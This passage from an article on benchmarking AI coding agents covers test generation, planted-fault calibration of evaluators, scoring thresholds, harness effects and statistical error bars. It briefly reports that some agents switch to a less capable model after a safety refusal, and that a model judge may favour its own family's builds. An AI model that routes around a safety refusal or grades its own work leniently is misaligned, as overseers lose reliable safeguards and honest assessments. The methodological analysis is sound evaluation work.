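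In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the evaluator copies the agent's code to a separate environment where the original program is absent, runs each test command and compares the output with the original's. A test fails if even one character differs. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the same job would take an unaided engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests but failed one involving a rarely used command for editing dates, so strictly speaking the task remained unsolved.

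For *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) had an agent write tests by running commands on the original program and recording the results. The agent had access to the program's source code and kept adding tests for lines that no earlier test had run. An automatic check flagged weak tests, such as those that looked only at the exit code, searched for a very short piece of text or accepted several alternative results. Yang and colleagues then discarded any test that the original program didn't pass every time, and any test that a dummy program passed. The dummy-program filter would be worth copying for web applications, where a blank page can serve as the dummy.

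The resulting 248,853 tests can still miss differences. *SpecFirst* (2026), which has agents write down a program's behaviour before rebuilding it, reports that the tests' average line coverage is 79.7%. On average, then, about a fifth of the original's code never runs during the tests, and a new program with a mistake in the equivalent part would still pass. Tests can also run a line without checking its result. Human-written tests are not obviously better, though. For jq, a popular tool for querying data, the generated tests covered 82.2% of the lines and the developers' own tests covered 81.7%.

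A test can wrongly fail a program over details that no user cares about, such as the last digit of a decimal. Yang and colleagues argue that testing them is fair because the agent can always run the original program and see what it prints. They also audited all 200 tasks and found no tests that used undocumented options or depended on such details. But if the original has a bug, a new program that behaves correctly will fail the test, while one that copies the bug will pass.

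When MirrorCode's full results appeared in mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the benchmark's developers as saying that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. On ProgramBench, none of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested in May 2026 fully solved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 again did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. The two benchmarks differ in their programs, budgets and access to tests, so the gap between 56% and zero is weak evidence about either benchmark. Yang and colleagues gave each attempt up to six hours, while one of the largest MirrorCode tasks ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.7, and current scores are probably higher on both benchmarks.

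This method doesn't suit an application built from a new idea, because there is no earlier program to define correct behaviour. An evaluator could build a reference version of the notes application, but comparing output character by character would fail every design except the evaluator's own.

Parts of a new application can still have a reference to check against. If the notes application could export a calendar file, an evaluator could test whether the file was valid by opening it in an existing calendar program. An evaluator can also check invoice totals and currency or unit conversions against a trusted calculator, regardless of how the page is designed.

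### Calibrating an evaluator with planted faults

Before relying on an automated evaluator, one can test it on applications with known faults. Liang and colleagues' broken twins are a small version of this, and *TestSuiteBench* judges test suites in a similar way. For the notes application, one would start with a build that two people have inspected and found to meet all eight requirements, then make copies with one fault each.

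| Planted fault | Breaks | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The login form accepts any password | R1 | Trying a wrong password |
| An edited note shows the new text until the page reloads | R3 | Reloading after the edit |
| Search works only after pressing Enter | R5 | Typing without pressing Enter |
| The server keeps notes in memory and never writes them to disk | R6 | Restarting the application |
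| Ben can change a note that Ana shared as read-only | R7 | Trying to edit as Ben, then looking as Ana |
| An invisible element covers the "Share" button | R7 | Clicking where a user would click |
| Any member can open a private note by its address | R8 | Opening Ana's address as Ben |

Faults from real builds are best, because an evaluator that finds invented faults may still miss the ones agents actually produce. Liang and colleagues chose types of defect that they had seen in trial runs. The search fault in the table is especially useful for testing a browser agent, because a model that has learned to press Enter after typing in a search field will do so and miss the fault.

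The set should also include copies with harmless changes, which ought to pass. A copy might replace "Save" with a tick symbol, reword the confirmation message, or put the search field behind a magnifying-glass icon. These copies are needed to measure false fails, as the calculator's "+" button shows.

The calibration then takes five steps:

1. Confirm by hand that each planted fault really occurs, and note every requirement it breaks.
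2. Mix the faulty, harmlessly changed and original copies, and run the evaluator on all of them several times. Nothing in the file names or instructions should hint at which is which.
3. Count the false passes, and divide by the number of criteria that should have failed.
4. Count the false fails, and divide by the number of criteria that should have passed.
5. Read the saved evidence for every mistake and decide whether the written steps, the agent or its tools caused it.

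The number of planted faults limits how low a miss rate the test can establish. If an evaluator misses a proportion *m* of all faults, the chance that it catches *n* independent faults in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives *m* ≈ 3/*n*. An evaluator that catches all 20 planted faults might therefore miss up to about 15% of such faults, and it would have to catch about 60 out of 60 to lower that limit to 5%. Running the same 20 faults three times doesn't count as 60, because the evaluator will tend to miss the same ones again.

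The two error rates also show how far to trust a published score. If *p* is the share of checks that an application truly meets, *f* the false-fail rate and *m* the false-pass rate, then on average

observed pass rate = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*m*

Liang and colleagues measured *f* at 25% and *m* at zero. At those rates, an application that truly meets 90% of its checks would score 67.5%, and one that meets 80% would score 60%. Both scores are at least 20 points too low, and the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. Solving the equation for *p* corrects for this, but only if both rates are about the same for every build. An agent that uses icons on its buttons may get more false fails than one that labels every button in words.

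The evaluator needs to be recalibrated after any change to its model, tools or instructions. Each calibration should include some new planted faults, because an evaluator tuned to catch a particular set of faults may still miss others.

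## Turning check results into a score

Testing one model on Vibe Code Bench produces 5,136 verdicts, one for each substep in the test set, which the leaderboard combines into a single percentage. The scoring rule can affect that percentage as much as the code does. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a benchmark of how code quality declines in AI-assisted projects, lists three solve rates for the same version of GPT-5.5. Of 196 checkpoints, it solved 128 (65%) under the "core" rule, 55 (28%) under "iso" and 28 (14%) under "strict".

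### When a workflow passes

Until November 2026, Vibe Code Bench counted a workflow as passed if at least 90% of its substeps succeeded. Tran and colleagues chose this threshold to tolerate minor errors while still requiring nearly all of the workflow to function. An alternative is to require every substep to succeed.

Suppose a workflow has ten substeps and each succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others.

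- All ten succeed: 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 73.7%
- Exactly one fails: 10 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹ ≈ 22.8%

The workflow therefore passes 96.5% of the time if nine successes are enough, and 73.7% of the time if all ten are necessary.

Real substeps aren't independent. If Ana can't log in to the notes application, she can't write, search or share a note, so failures cluster in the same workflows. In the extreme case, each workflow either succeeds completely or fails at every substep, and 97% of workflows pass under both rules. If instead no workflow had more than one failure, 30% would have exactly one, so the nine-of-ten rule would pass every workflow and the strict rule only 70%. With the same 97% substep success rate, the gap between the rules can therefore be anywhere from zero to 30 percentage points, and the only way to find it is to count the workflows that pass under each rule.

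A percentage threshold also treats short and long workflows differently. Nine substeps allow no failures under the 90% rule, because eight out of nine is only 88.9%. Ten substeps allow one failure and 20 allow two. With independent substeps that each succeed 97% of the time, the chances of passing are:

| Substeps | Failures allowed by the 90% rule | Passes under the 90% rule | Passes if all must succeed |
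|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 10 | 1 | 96.5% | 73.7% |
| 19 | 1 | 89.0% | 56.1% |
| 20 | 2 | 97.9% | 54.4% |

Adding a tenth substep to a workflow with nine makes it much easier to pass, which is surely unintended. Workflows in the test set average about 11 substeps, so many are probably close to this boundary.

A worse problem is that the 90% rule gives every substep the same weight. Here is a ten-step workflow run on the notes application whose database rejects every new note:

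| | Substep | Expected result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the address | The login page loads | Pass |
| 2 | Sign up as Ana | The application accepts the new account | Pass |
| 3 | Log in | An empty list appears | Pass |
| 4 | Start a new note | An empty editor opens | Pass |
| 5 | Type "buy milk" | The text appears | Pass |
| 6 | Save the note | The note appears in the list | Pass |
| 7 | Open it from the list | It reads "buy milk" | Pass |
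| 8 | Return to the list | The note is there | Pass |
| 9 | Search for "milk" | The note is in the results | Pass |
| 10 | Reload the page | The note is still there | Fail |

Nine of the ten substeps succeed because the page holds the note in the browser's memory, so the workflow passes even though the application saves nothing. If the test writer had put the reload right after step 6, the three steps after it would also have failed, and the workflow would have failed under either rule.

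Evaluators make mistakes, which is still a reason to allow some tolerance. If an evaluator wrongly fails 1% of working substeps, a flawless workflow of ten substeps fails about 10% of the time when all ten must pass, and 0.4% of the time when nine passes are enough.

### Requirements with a veto

Weighting every requirement equally causes a similar problem. An application that meets seven of the notes application's eight requirements scores 87.5%, whichever one it fails. If it fails only R5 (search as you type), it is still useful for keeping notes, but if it fails only R8, nobody should use it because it shows private notes to strangers.

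An evaluator can give an application a score of zero if it fails any vital requirement. This brings the score closer to what a user would decide. But someone has to choose which requirements are vital, and an evaluator who chooses after seeing the results could pick the ones that a disliked agent failed. A single false fail on a vital requirement can also reduce a good application's score to zero.

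The evaluator should probably leave the mean unchanged and report failures of vital requirements beside it. For the notes application, the vital requirements might be creating a note (R2), surviving a restart (R6) and keeping notes private (R8). The evaluator should settle this list at the same time as the acceptance criteria, and have a person confirm each vital failure.

### From workflows to one percentage

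An application that doesn't start scores zero on Vibe Code Bench. This is the right default because an average over only the applications that start, such as ABC-Bench's functional rate, can overstate an agent's ability.

The evaluator then has to decide what to average. Pooling all substeps is the most forgiving method. An application with ten workflows of ten substeps, each with one broken step, would score 90% even if no workflow could be completed. Tran and colleagues score whole workflows so that successes in one can't make up for a broken core step in another.

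An evaluator can pool workflows across all applications, or score each application and average the scores. The results can differ widely. If an agent passes all 6 workflows of a small application and none of the 23 in a large one, pooling gives 6 out of 29, or 21%, while averaging gives 50%. Vibe Code Bench averages application scores, which suits most users because they want to know how much of their own application will work. But it also makes a workflow in the smallest application count almost four times as much as one in the largest.

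Under either method, a feature that several tests cover counts several times. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 new ProgramBench-style tasks, includes controls against duplicated tests for reasons like this.

The mix of applications also affects the score. In the March 2026 results, GPT-5.3-Codex beat Claude Opus 4.6 61.8% to 57.6%. It led 71% to 64% on the 37 applications that needed no outside service, but Claude Opus 4.6 led about 40% to 35% on the 13 that had to send email, take payments or both. A test set of mostly online shops might well have had a different winner, although 13 applications are too few to be sure.

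### The regrade of November 2026

Version 1.1.1 of Vibe Code Bench shows how much a score can depend on grading. Vals AI regraded existing builds but changed several parts of the grading at once.

| Change | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Every substep of a workflow must succeed, instead of 90% | Lower |
| A second judge model reviews each reported failure | Higher |
| Vals AI repaired or removed steps that were impossible or ambiguous | Mostly higher |
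| A newer model operates the browser | Could go either way |

Vals AI attributes the general fall in scores to the stricter pass rule, which very likely did lower them. But other changes should have raised scores, so the rule alone may have lowered them by more than the totals show. Vals AI could isolate the rule's effect without further testing by recounting the new verdicts under the old 90% rule.

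Scores from before the regrade are available for two models that are still on the leaderboard. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), published on 9 October, compared single agents with teams of agents. These are its results for single agents at maximum reasoning effort, next to the current standings:

| | 9 October, old grading | 3 December, new grading |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.8% | 78.5% |
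| GPT-6 Sol | 89.0% | 71.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 dropped by 11 points and GPT-6 Sol by 17, so Claude Opus 5.5's lead grew from less than one point to almost seven. Some of the difference may come from the builds. The two columns probably describe different ones, since GPT-6 Sol's applications cost $4.82 each in the October study and $26.36 each on the leaderboard. The larger drop is therefore not enough to conclude that GPT-6 Sol's applications had more workflows with a single broken step.

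The stricter rule was probably still a good change. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 89.8% and 93.2% in all four set-ups, which left little room to distinguish good results from better ones. Requiring an application to pass every substep is fair only if a sound application can pass them all, so the faulty steps had to be removed at the same time.

The leaders on 3 December 2026, all using the same harness, were:

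| Rank | Model | Score | Cost per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.5% | $22.13 |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% | $19.73 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 80.2% | $6.76 |
| 4 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.5% | $3.23 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.7% | $33.37 |
| 6 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 78.6% | $7.92 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.5% | $35.77 |

Second and seventh place are 2.4 points apart. The leading models' standard errors in March were between 4 and 5 points, so this gap is too small to say much about the order. The progress since March is much clearer. Muse Ember, in 37th place, scored 64.0% at about five cents per application, while the best model in March scored 61.8% at $11.91 per application under the looser pass rule.

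### What the average hides

A mean of 83.5% doesn't reveal how often a user gets an application that fully works. Claude Fable 5.2 could have reached it with one or two broken workflows in every application, or with 41 perfect applications out of 50 and almost nothing working in the other nine. Take two invented agents that each build ten applications with ten workflows:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
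| Workflows passed in each application | 8 in all ten | 10 in seven, 5 in two, 0 in one |
| Mean score | 80% | 80% |
| Applications that pass everything | 0 | 7 |
| Applications that score zero | 0 | 1 |

Someone who wants a finished application and can throw away a bad one is better off with agent B. A developer who plans to repair the result anyway might prefer agent A, because they would never have to start over.

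Real results in March looked more like agent B's, but with far fewer perfect applications. GPT-5.3-Codex's scores clustered at the two ends of the scale. Its mean score was 61.8%, with a standard error of 4.71 points over 50 applications. That implies a standard deviation of about 33 points (4.71 × √50), so the mean poorly predicted the score of any one application. The top five models built 250 applications between them, of which 32 scored zero and only 22 passed every workflow.

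Perfect applications can be this rare even when high scores are common. An application that passes eight of its nine workflows scores 88.9%, which puts it in the highest band of Tran and colleagues' histogram even though one feature is still broken. Tran and colleagues also found that better models scored higher mainly because fewer of their applications scored zero. The mean may therefore rise because fewer applications fail completely, while the share that a user could rely on without repairs barely changes.

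Zhong and colleagues use that share as ViBench's headline figure. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both since superseded, scored highest, with 46% and 42% of their builds fully correct on the first attempt. No open-weight model exceeded 12%. The share was far lower, at 8.8%, for the top five models on Vibe Code Bench, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. However, the benchmarks use different tasks and tests, and some ViBench tasks only add a feature to an existing application.

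The share of perfect applications counts an application with one broken workflow the same as one that never opened, so it can't distinguish between agents that rarely finish anything. It is also very sensitive to false fails. An application in Vibe Code Bench has about 103 substeps on average. If the evaluator wrongly failed 1% of working substeps, independently, a flawless application would get a perfect score only about a third of the time.

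For these reasons, it is best to publish both kinds of figure. ProgramBench Vetted gives the share of tasks solved completely, the share almost solved, and the mean. In Google's Android Bench, which tests how well models help with Android programming, two measures rank the same models differently. According to IT之家's *谷歌更新Android Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 led in late October with a pass rate of 40%, against 29.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 21.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. But it had the lowest completion rate of the three, at 80.9%, compared with 82.8% and 81.8%. This reversal is hard to interpret because the article doesn't explain how Google calculates completion, so every published rate should come with a definition.

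### A minimum set of figures

A short results statement can contain most of what a reader needs. For an invented agent, it might read:

> The agent built 50 applications, of which 48 started. On average, an application passed 78% of its workflows when a pass required every substep, and 86% when it required 90% of substeps. Fourteen applications passed everything, and four scored zero, including the two that did not start. Seven applications, including those four, failed at least one vital requirement.

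Most of these figures come from the same verdicts, so they take almost no extra work. Reporting the mean under two thresholds shows how many workflows fail by a single step, and it lets readers compare the result with older scores if the rule changes later. The evaluator should also name the versions of the tests and the grader, because Vibe Code Bench scores from before and after 23 November 2026 are different measurements.

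A report with room for one more item should include a table of each application's score. Vals AI shows a histogram of these scores with its leaderboard. A table is even more useful because it lets readers calculate a different average, leave out applications unlike their own, or look up the one most like what they want to build.

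## Making the comparison between conditions fair

Suppose agent A meets seven of the notes application's eight requirements and agent B meets five. If A ran on a faster machine, or somebody answered a question for it halfway through, the difference may have little to do with the agents. A fair comparison keeps everything the same except the condition under study, such as the model, the harness or the way of writing the specification. Some things can't all be equal at once, so the evaluator has to choose which to keep equal. Even with careful controls, chance can produce a gap of several points.

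### What to hold equal and how to check it

| Hold equal | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Specification text | Compare checksums (short codes that change if any character changes) of the files the agents received |
| Starting workspace | Start every run from the same container image, with no memory or settings from earlier sessions |
| Model version | Log the model name that the provider returns with each reply |
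| Tools | Save the list of tools that each agent can call, and try each tool once |
| Network access | Send all traffic through one server that applies the same rules and keeps a log |
| Computing resources | Record the processor and memory limits, and how many runs share a machine |
| Stopping rule | Record why each run ended: the agent finished, it hit a limit, or something crashed |
| Evaluator | Grade every condition with the same tests, model and instructions |
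| Human interventions | Write the permitted messages in advance, and log each one that somebody sends |

An evaluator should check the logs as well as the settings, because a run may not follow its settings. *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, describes agents that switch to another model, often a less capable one, after a safety refusal. An evaluator who recorded only the model chosen at the start would credit the result to the wrong model.

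Agents given the same tools may not be able to use them equally well. In the March 2026 results of Vibe Code Bench, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 could open their applications in a browser but couldn't see the page as an image. When Tran and colleagues switched off vision for GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 20 applications, both scored lower, so the three open models were probably at some disadvantage. Lack of vision doesn't explain most of the gap, since the closed models still scored higher than the open ones when their vision was off.

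The same reasoning-effort setting can also affect models differently. Raising it improved the scores of the GPT model and Gemini 3.1 Pro but made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6, for which the setting is only a suggestion. Tran and colleagues gave every model its highest available setting, so they compared each model at its best. This is reasonable as long as the evaluator discloses it.

Computing resources are easy to forget, but Anthropic argues that two agents with different resources and time limits aren't taking the same test. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a command-line terminal, scores differed by 6 percentage points between Anthropic's most and least generous set-ups.

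The evaluator also needs a written rule for whether to repeat runs that crash or otherwise fail. Artificial Analysis repeats an attempt up to ten times if the provider's safety system blocks it, but gives a zero if the model itself refuses. Without a written rule, an evaluator may be more willing to repeat a failed run for an agent that usually does well.

If an agent asks a question, it should get the same reply as any other agent would, such as "Follow the specification and use your own judgement." Comparisons that include corrective iterations need a fixed template for the feedback and a cap on the number of rounds, like those in the study of agentic IDEs by Marceca and colleagues. Otherwise, two inspectors can give very different amounts of help and both record "one round".

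Evaluators should mix runs of the different conditions in random order. If all of condition A's runs take place on Monday and all of condition B's on Friday, a model update or a busy server in between will look like a difference between the agents.

An evaluator could check the whole procedure by running one condition twice under two labels and putting both sets of builds through the full process. If a clear difference appears, something other than the condition is affecting the scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study of changes in models' behaviour, includes a similar null test that compares two samples from the same model.

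### Equal time, equal turns or equal cost

A time limit favours fast models and fast servers. A turn limit favours agents that do a lot in each turn, and a cost limit favours cheap ones. Three models near the top of Vals AI's leaderboard on 3 December 2026 show how much this matters. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

| | Score | Time per application | Tokens | Cost |
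|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% | 61 min | 117.0 million | $19.73 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 80.2% | 24 min | 18.5 million | $6.76 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.5% | 48 min | 13.9 million | $3.23 |

The three scores are almost the same. A 30-minute limit would probably put Gemini 4 Neon ahead, because the other two would often run out of time. A $5 limit would probably favour GPT-6.2 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5.5 would do worse under either limit. The results are hard to predict, though, because an agent that is told its budget may work differently.

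Limiting turns is no more neutral. When earlier models built Zeeter, the short-message network, Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning took 121 actions and GPT-5.2 took 264. A cap of 150 actions would have stopped GPT-5.2 a little more than halfway through. The amount of work per action also varies, since an agent can run ten terminal commands in one action or spread them over ten.

Comparing models at equal cost reflects what buyers care about, but the result depends on providers' prices. If a provider halved its prices, its model could win the comparison without having changed. An equal-cost comparison also has to specify how many attempts each model gets. One average build by Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs as much as six by GPT-6.2 Sol, and a user with a good way of testing the six could keep the best one.

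Krishnan justified the five-hour limit in Vibe Code Bench by noting that a time limit also works for human developers and for products that hide their turn counts. Tran and colleagues add that real projects have deadlines.

A generous limit on cost or time still lets agents use different amounts of resources, so the evaluator has to report what each one used. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* gives each agent's score, cost, tokens and working time, excluding the time spent starting the environment and grading the result. For most readers this is more useful than a comparison under one equal budget, because they can see which agents fit their own. Someone who has only $5 or 30 minutes per application should run the comparison under that limit.

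### One common harness or the tools as shipped

Vibe Code Bench runs every model in a modified version of OpenHands, an open-source harness, and requires React, Vite and Supabase. This keeps differences between frameworks out of the scores, but the scores then apply only to that technology stack, and a model gets no credit for writing excellent code in another framework. An evaluator comparing products for beginners should let each product choose its own stack, because that choice is part of what the product does for them.

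The choice of harness can matter just as much, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS tested three OpenAI models on programming tasks in existing projects, using Terminus 2, a simple harness that offers only a terminal, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| | Terminus 2 | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 points |
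| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 points |

The largest model led the smallest by 13 points in the common harness but by less than three in Codex. Both comparisons are fair, but a buyer would draw very different conclusions from them about whether the larger model is worth its price.

Other studies found smaller effects on success. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Each model's pass rate differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. The Belgian research centre imec also compared three harnesses with two models and found that the choice of harness changed the number of solved tasks by only two or three. None of these studies involved whole applications, where an agent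 works for longer and the harness has more chances to help or hinder it.

A common harness is better for comparing models, while testing tools as shipped is better for choosing a product. If an evaluator tests Claude in one company's product and GPT in another's, it is a mistake to credit the difference in results to the models. Separating the effect of the model from that of the harness requires running the same models in several harnesses. Artificial Analysis does this with GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, using each harness's default or recommended settings. Its main table lists each combination of agent, model and reasoning setting in its own row.

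### Five formats of one specification

An evaluator can also hold the agent constant and vary the specification. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, described one server program for managing tasks in five ways:

- ordinary prose
- Mermaid diagrams (drawn from short text commands) with a numbered list of rules
- the Mermaid version plus an OpenAPI description of every endpoint
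- C4, a notation that describes a system in layers
- TypeScript contracts, which declare in code what each part accepts and returns

The five versions differed in format but were meant to have the same content: seven components, 25 endpoints and six rules, such as a ban on direct calls between services. Six models each built the program three times from each version, for a total of 90 runs. Every run started in an empty folder with the same instructions, the same five tools and a limit of 50 turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the code from 1 to 10 for architecture, completeness, quality and how well it followed the rules, without being told which format the agent had received. Canedo also recorded whether each agent ever ran the demonstration script for its program.

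| Model | Average score | Lowest and highest format | Spread | Ran its own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.42 | 8.33–8.50 | 0.17 | 100% of runs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.55 | 5.58–7.25 | 1.67 | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 7.08 | 6.58–7.50 | 0.92 | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.68 | 6.08–6.92 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.07 | 4.50–6.92 | 2.42 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.35 | 5.75–6.83 | 1.08 | 0% |

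Canedo concludes that the format matters a good deal for weaker models but barely for the strongest ones. All six models are now out of date, but the question still matters in practice to anyone who writes specifications for a cheap model.

The table supports the conclusion only loosely. GPT-5's spread is slightly larger than GPT-5-mini's. Canedo states that every structured format beat prose on the smaller models, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.50 with TypeScript contracts and 5.83 with prose. Whether a model runs its own program is also an imperfect sign of ability. GPT-5 ran its program less often than Haiku but scored higher, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never ran its program but scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

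Random variation between runs is a larger problem. Sonnet's three runs with Mermaid diagrams scored 9.50, 8.75 and 7.25, a range of 2.25 points, which is 13 times the spread between its averages for the different formats. Even if format made no difference, runs that vary this much would typically produce a gap of about one point between the best and worst of five three-run averages. The spreads for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are all about that size. Gemini 2.5 Pro's spread is larger, but it falls to 1.09 without the TypeScript result.

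Canedo acknowledges that three runs per cell are too few and reports no significance tests, but prints the individual scores for Sonnet and Haiku. A standard analysis of variance on Haiku's 15 scores gives *p* ≈ 0.21, so differences at least this large would appear about one time in five if the format had no effect. A test of whether format matters more for Haiku than for Sonnet gives *p* ≈ 0.41. Format could still matter quite a lot to Sonnet despite the small spread in its scores, because the 95% interval for the difference between any two formats extends about 1.3 points on either side of the observed difference. Detecting a one-point difference reliably would take about eight runs per format, and detecting a half-point difference would take about 33.

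Canedo considers the automatic checks stronger evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash covered 33% of the endpoints with prose and 100% with TypeScript contracts, and Canedo thinks this improvement needs no statistical test because the count is exact. But an exact count doesn't remove the variation between runs. The model's five results were 33%, 33%, 33%, 67% and 100%, which strongly suggests that each run covered either all the endpoints or none. If so, the comparison is between one success in three runs and three in three. Chance alone would produce a split that favours TypeScript this strongly one time in five. The effect may well be real, since typed contracts give a weak model a list to work through, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

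Sonnet, one of the models being compared, was also the judge, and it gave its own 15 builds the highest average score. Any bias towards its own builds matters little when comparing formats within one model, because it would apply to all five formats, but it matters a great deal when comparing models. Canedo had GPT-5, which was also being compared, regrade 30 builds and received 28 usable replies. GPT-5's scores were higher for all three families, by 0.67 points for Anthropic's models, 1.00 for OpenAI's and 1.08 for Google's. Canedo reads this as general leniency with no family bias. But Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was 0.61 points with Sonnet as judge and 0.28 with GPT-5, as one would expect if either judge slightly favoured its own family. With eight to ten builds per family, the difference could also be chance. A judge from outside the three families would have been a better choice.

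A new study could easily avoid two further weaknesses. Canedo ran the six models one after another, so changes in the providers' services could have affected the comparison. The team that wrote the five versions also checked that they were equivalent. A stronger check would be to give each version to a different person, ask for a list of everything it requires, and compare the lists.

Unequal content can make a comparison misleading. In an extra test, Sonnet built the program three times from a description that left out the architecture, and the average score fell from 8.42 to 5.08. All the endpoints were present and the demonstration worked, but the judge marked the builds against rules the agent had never seen. The drop mainly shows that the agent didn't follow rules it wasn't given, although Canedo takes it as proof that architectural guidance helps.

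### Hiding the condition from inspectors

Inspectors can bias a comparison without meaning to. Someone who expects Claude to do well may search a little longer for a missing "Share" button in its application. The evaluator should give the builds neutral names and remove anything that identifies the agent, such as a credit in the page footer. In Tran and colleagues' study, the human reviewers didn't know which model had made which application.

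Some clues are hard to remove. Krishnan noticed that most applications by Qwen and GLM models in 2025 had no visual styling, so an experienced inspector could have recognised them at a glance. Automated judges can pick up clues too. In Canedo's experiment, some agents wrote comments that cited the numbered design decisions in their specification, so the judge could have inferred that those agents hadn't worked from prose. It helps to ask inspectors at the end to guess which agent made each build. If they guess much better than chance, the evaluator should report that.

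Each inspector should check builds from every condition. Suppose a strict inspector wrongly fails 10% of working features and a lenient one wrongly fails 2%. If the strict one inspects all of agent A's builds and the lenient one all of agent B's, two flawless agents will score 8 percentage points apart. If both inspectors check both agents' builds, the strictness affects A and B equally. Tran and colleagues' reviewers tested all three models' versions of every application they reviewed.

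The order in which an inspector checks the builds also matters. By the third notes application, the inspector knows the script and is probably faster and more tired. A good first build may make an average second one look worse. With three agents and six applications, the evaluator can use each of the six possible orders once, so that every agent comes first, second and third equally often. In a larger study, random orders work nearly as well.

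### Error bars for the top two models of March 2026

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 61.77% on Vibe Code Bench, with a standard error of 4.71 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.57%, with a standard error of 4.37. The standard error estimates how far an average over these 50 applications would typically be from the average over an unlimited supply of similar ones. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is

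√(4.71² + 4.37²) ≈ 6.4

The difference is 4.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −8.4 to 16.8, so these figures don't show which model was better.

But the two scores aren't independent, because both models built the same 50 applications. Suppose A scores 90%, 50% and 10% on three applications and B scores 85%, 45% and 5%. Both averages are very uncertain, yet A is ahead by exactly 5 points every time. Pairing takes advantage of this by calculating the difference for each application first and then averaging the differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the result as

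√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B)

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores across the applications. For the top two models, this gives:

| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | −8.4 to 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | −4.7 to 13.1 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | −2.7 to 11.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.2 to 8.2 |

Tran and colleagues report a standard error for each model but not the correlation between models' scores. Their results for easy, medium and hard applications allow a rough estimate. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 82%, 58% and 13% on these groups, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73%, 54% and 21%. Both models scored lower on harder applications, and this pattern alone implies a correlation of about 0.4. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for tests with right and wrong answers: the paired standard error is usually close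 to the standard error for one model. Here that would be about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

Pairing probably removes about half of the variance without requiring more runs, but the top two are still too close to tell apart. At a correlation of 0.5, reliably detecting a difference of 4.2 points would take about 460 applications.

These intervals may still be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that the usual formulas, which rely on the central limit theorem, tend to underestimate uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items, and this comparison has only 50 applications. A simple alternative is a sign-flip test. The evaluator gives each of the 50 differences a random plus or minus sign, averages them, and repeats this 10,000 times. The share of these averages at least as far from zero as the real one estimates how often chance alone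 would produce a difference that large.

Comparing many conditions also produces apparent differences by chance. Seven models make 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, about one pair would appear different at the usual 5% level. The 53 models on the December leaderboard make 1,378 pairs, of which about 69 would appear different. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about rankings need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs. Choosing one or two comparisons in advance is often better, because the correction is then small.

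### Fresh builds and frozen builds

An agent that builds the same application twice will usually produce two different programs. To measure how much this matters, Tran and colleagues had three models each build six applications five times and graded every build once. The table compares these builds with the 18 frozen builds that their evaluator graded five times each.

| | Fresh builds | Frozen builds, graded repeatedly |
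|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% ± 3.5 | 37.6% ± 1.0 |
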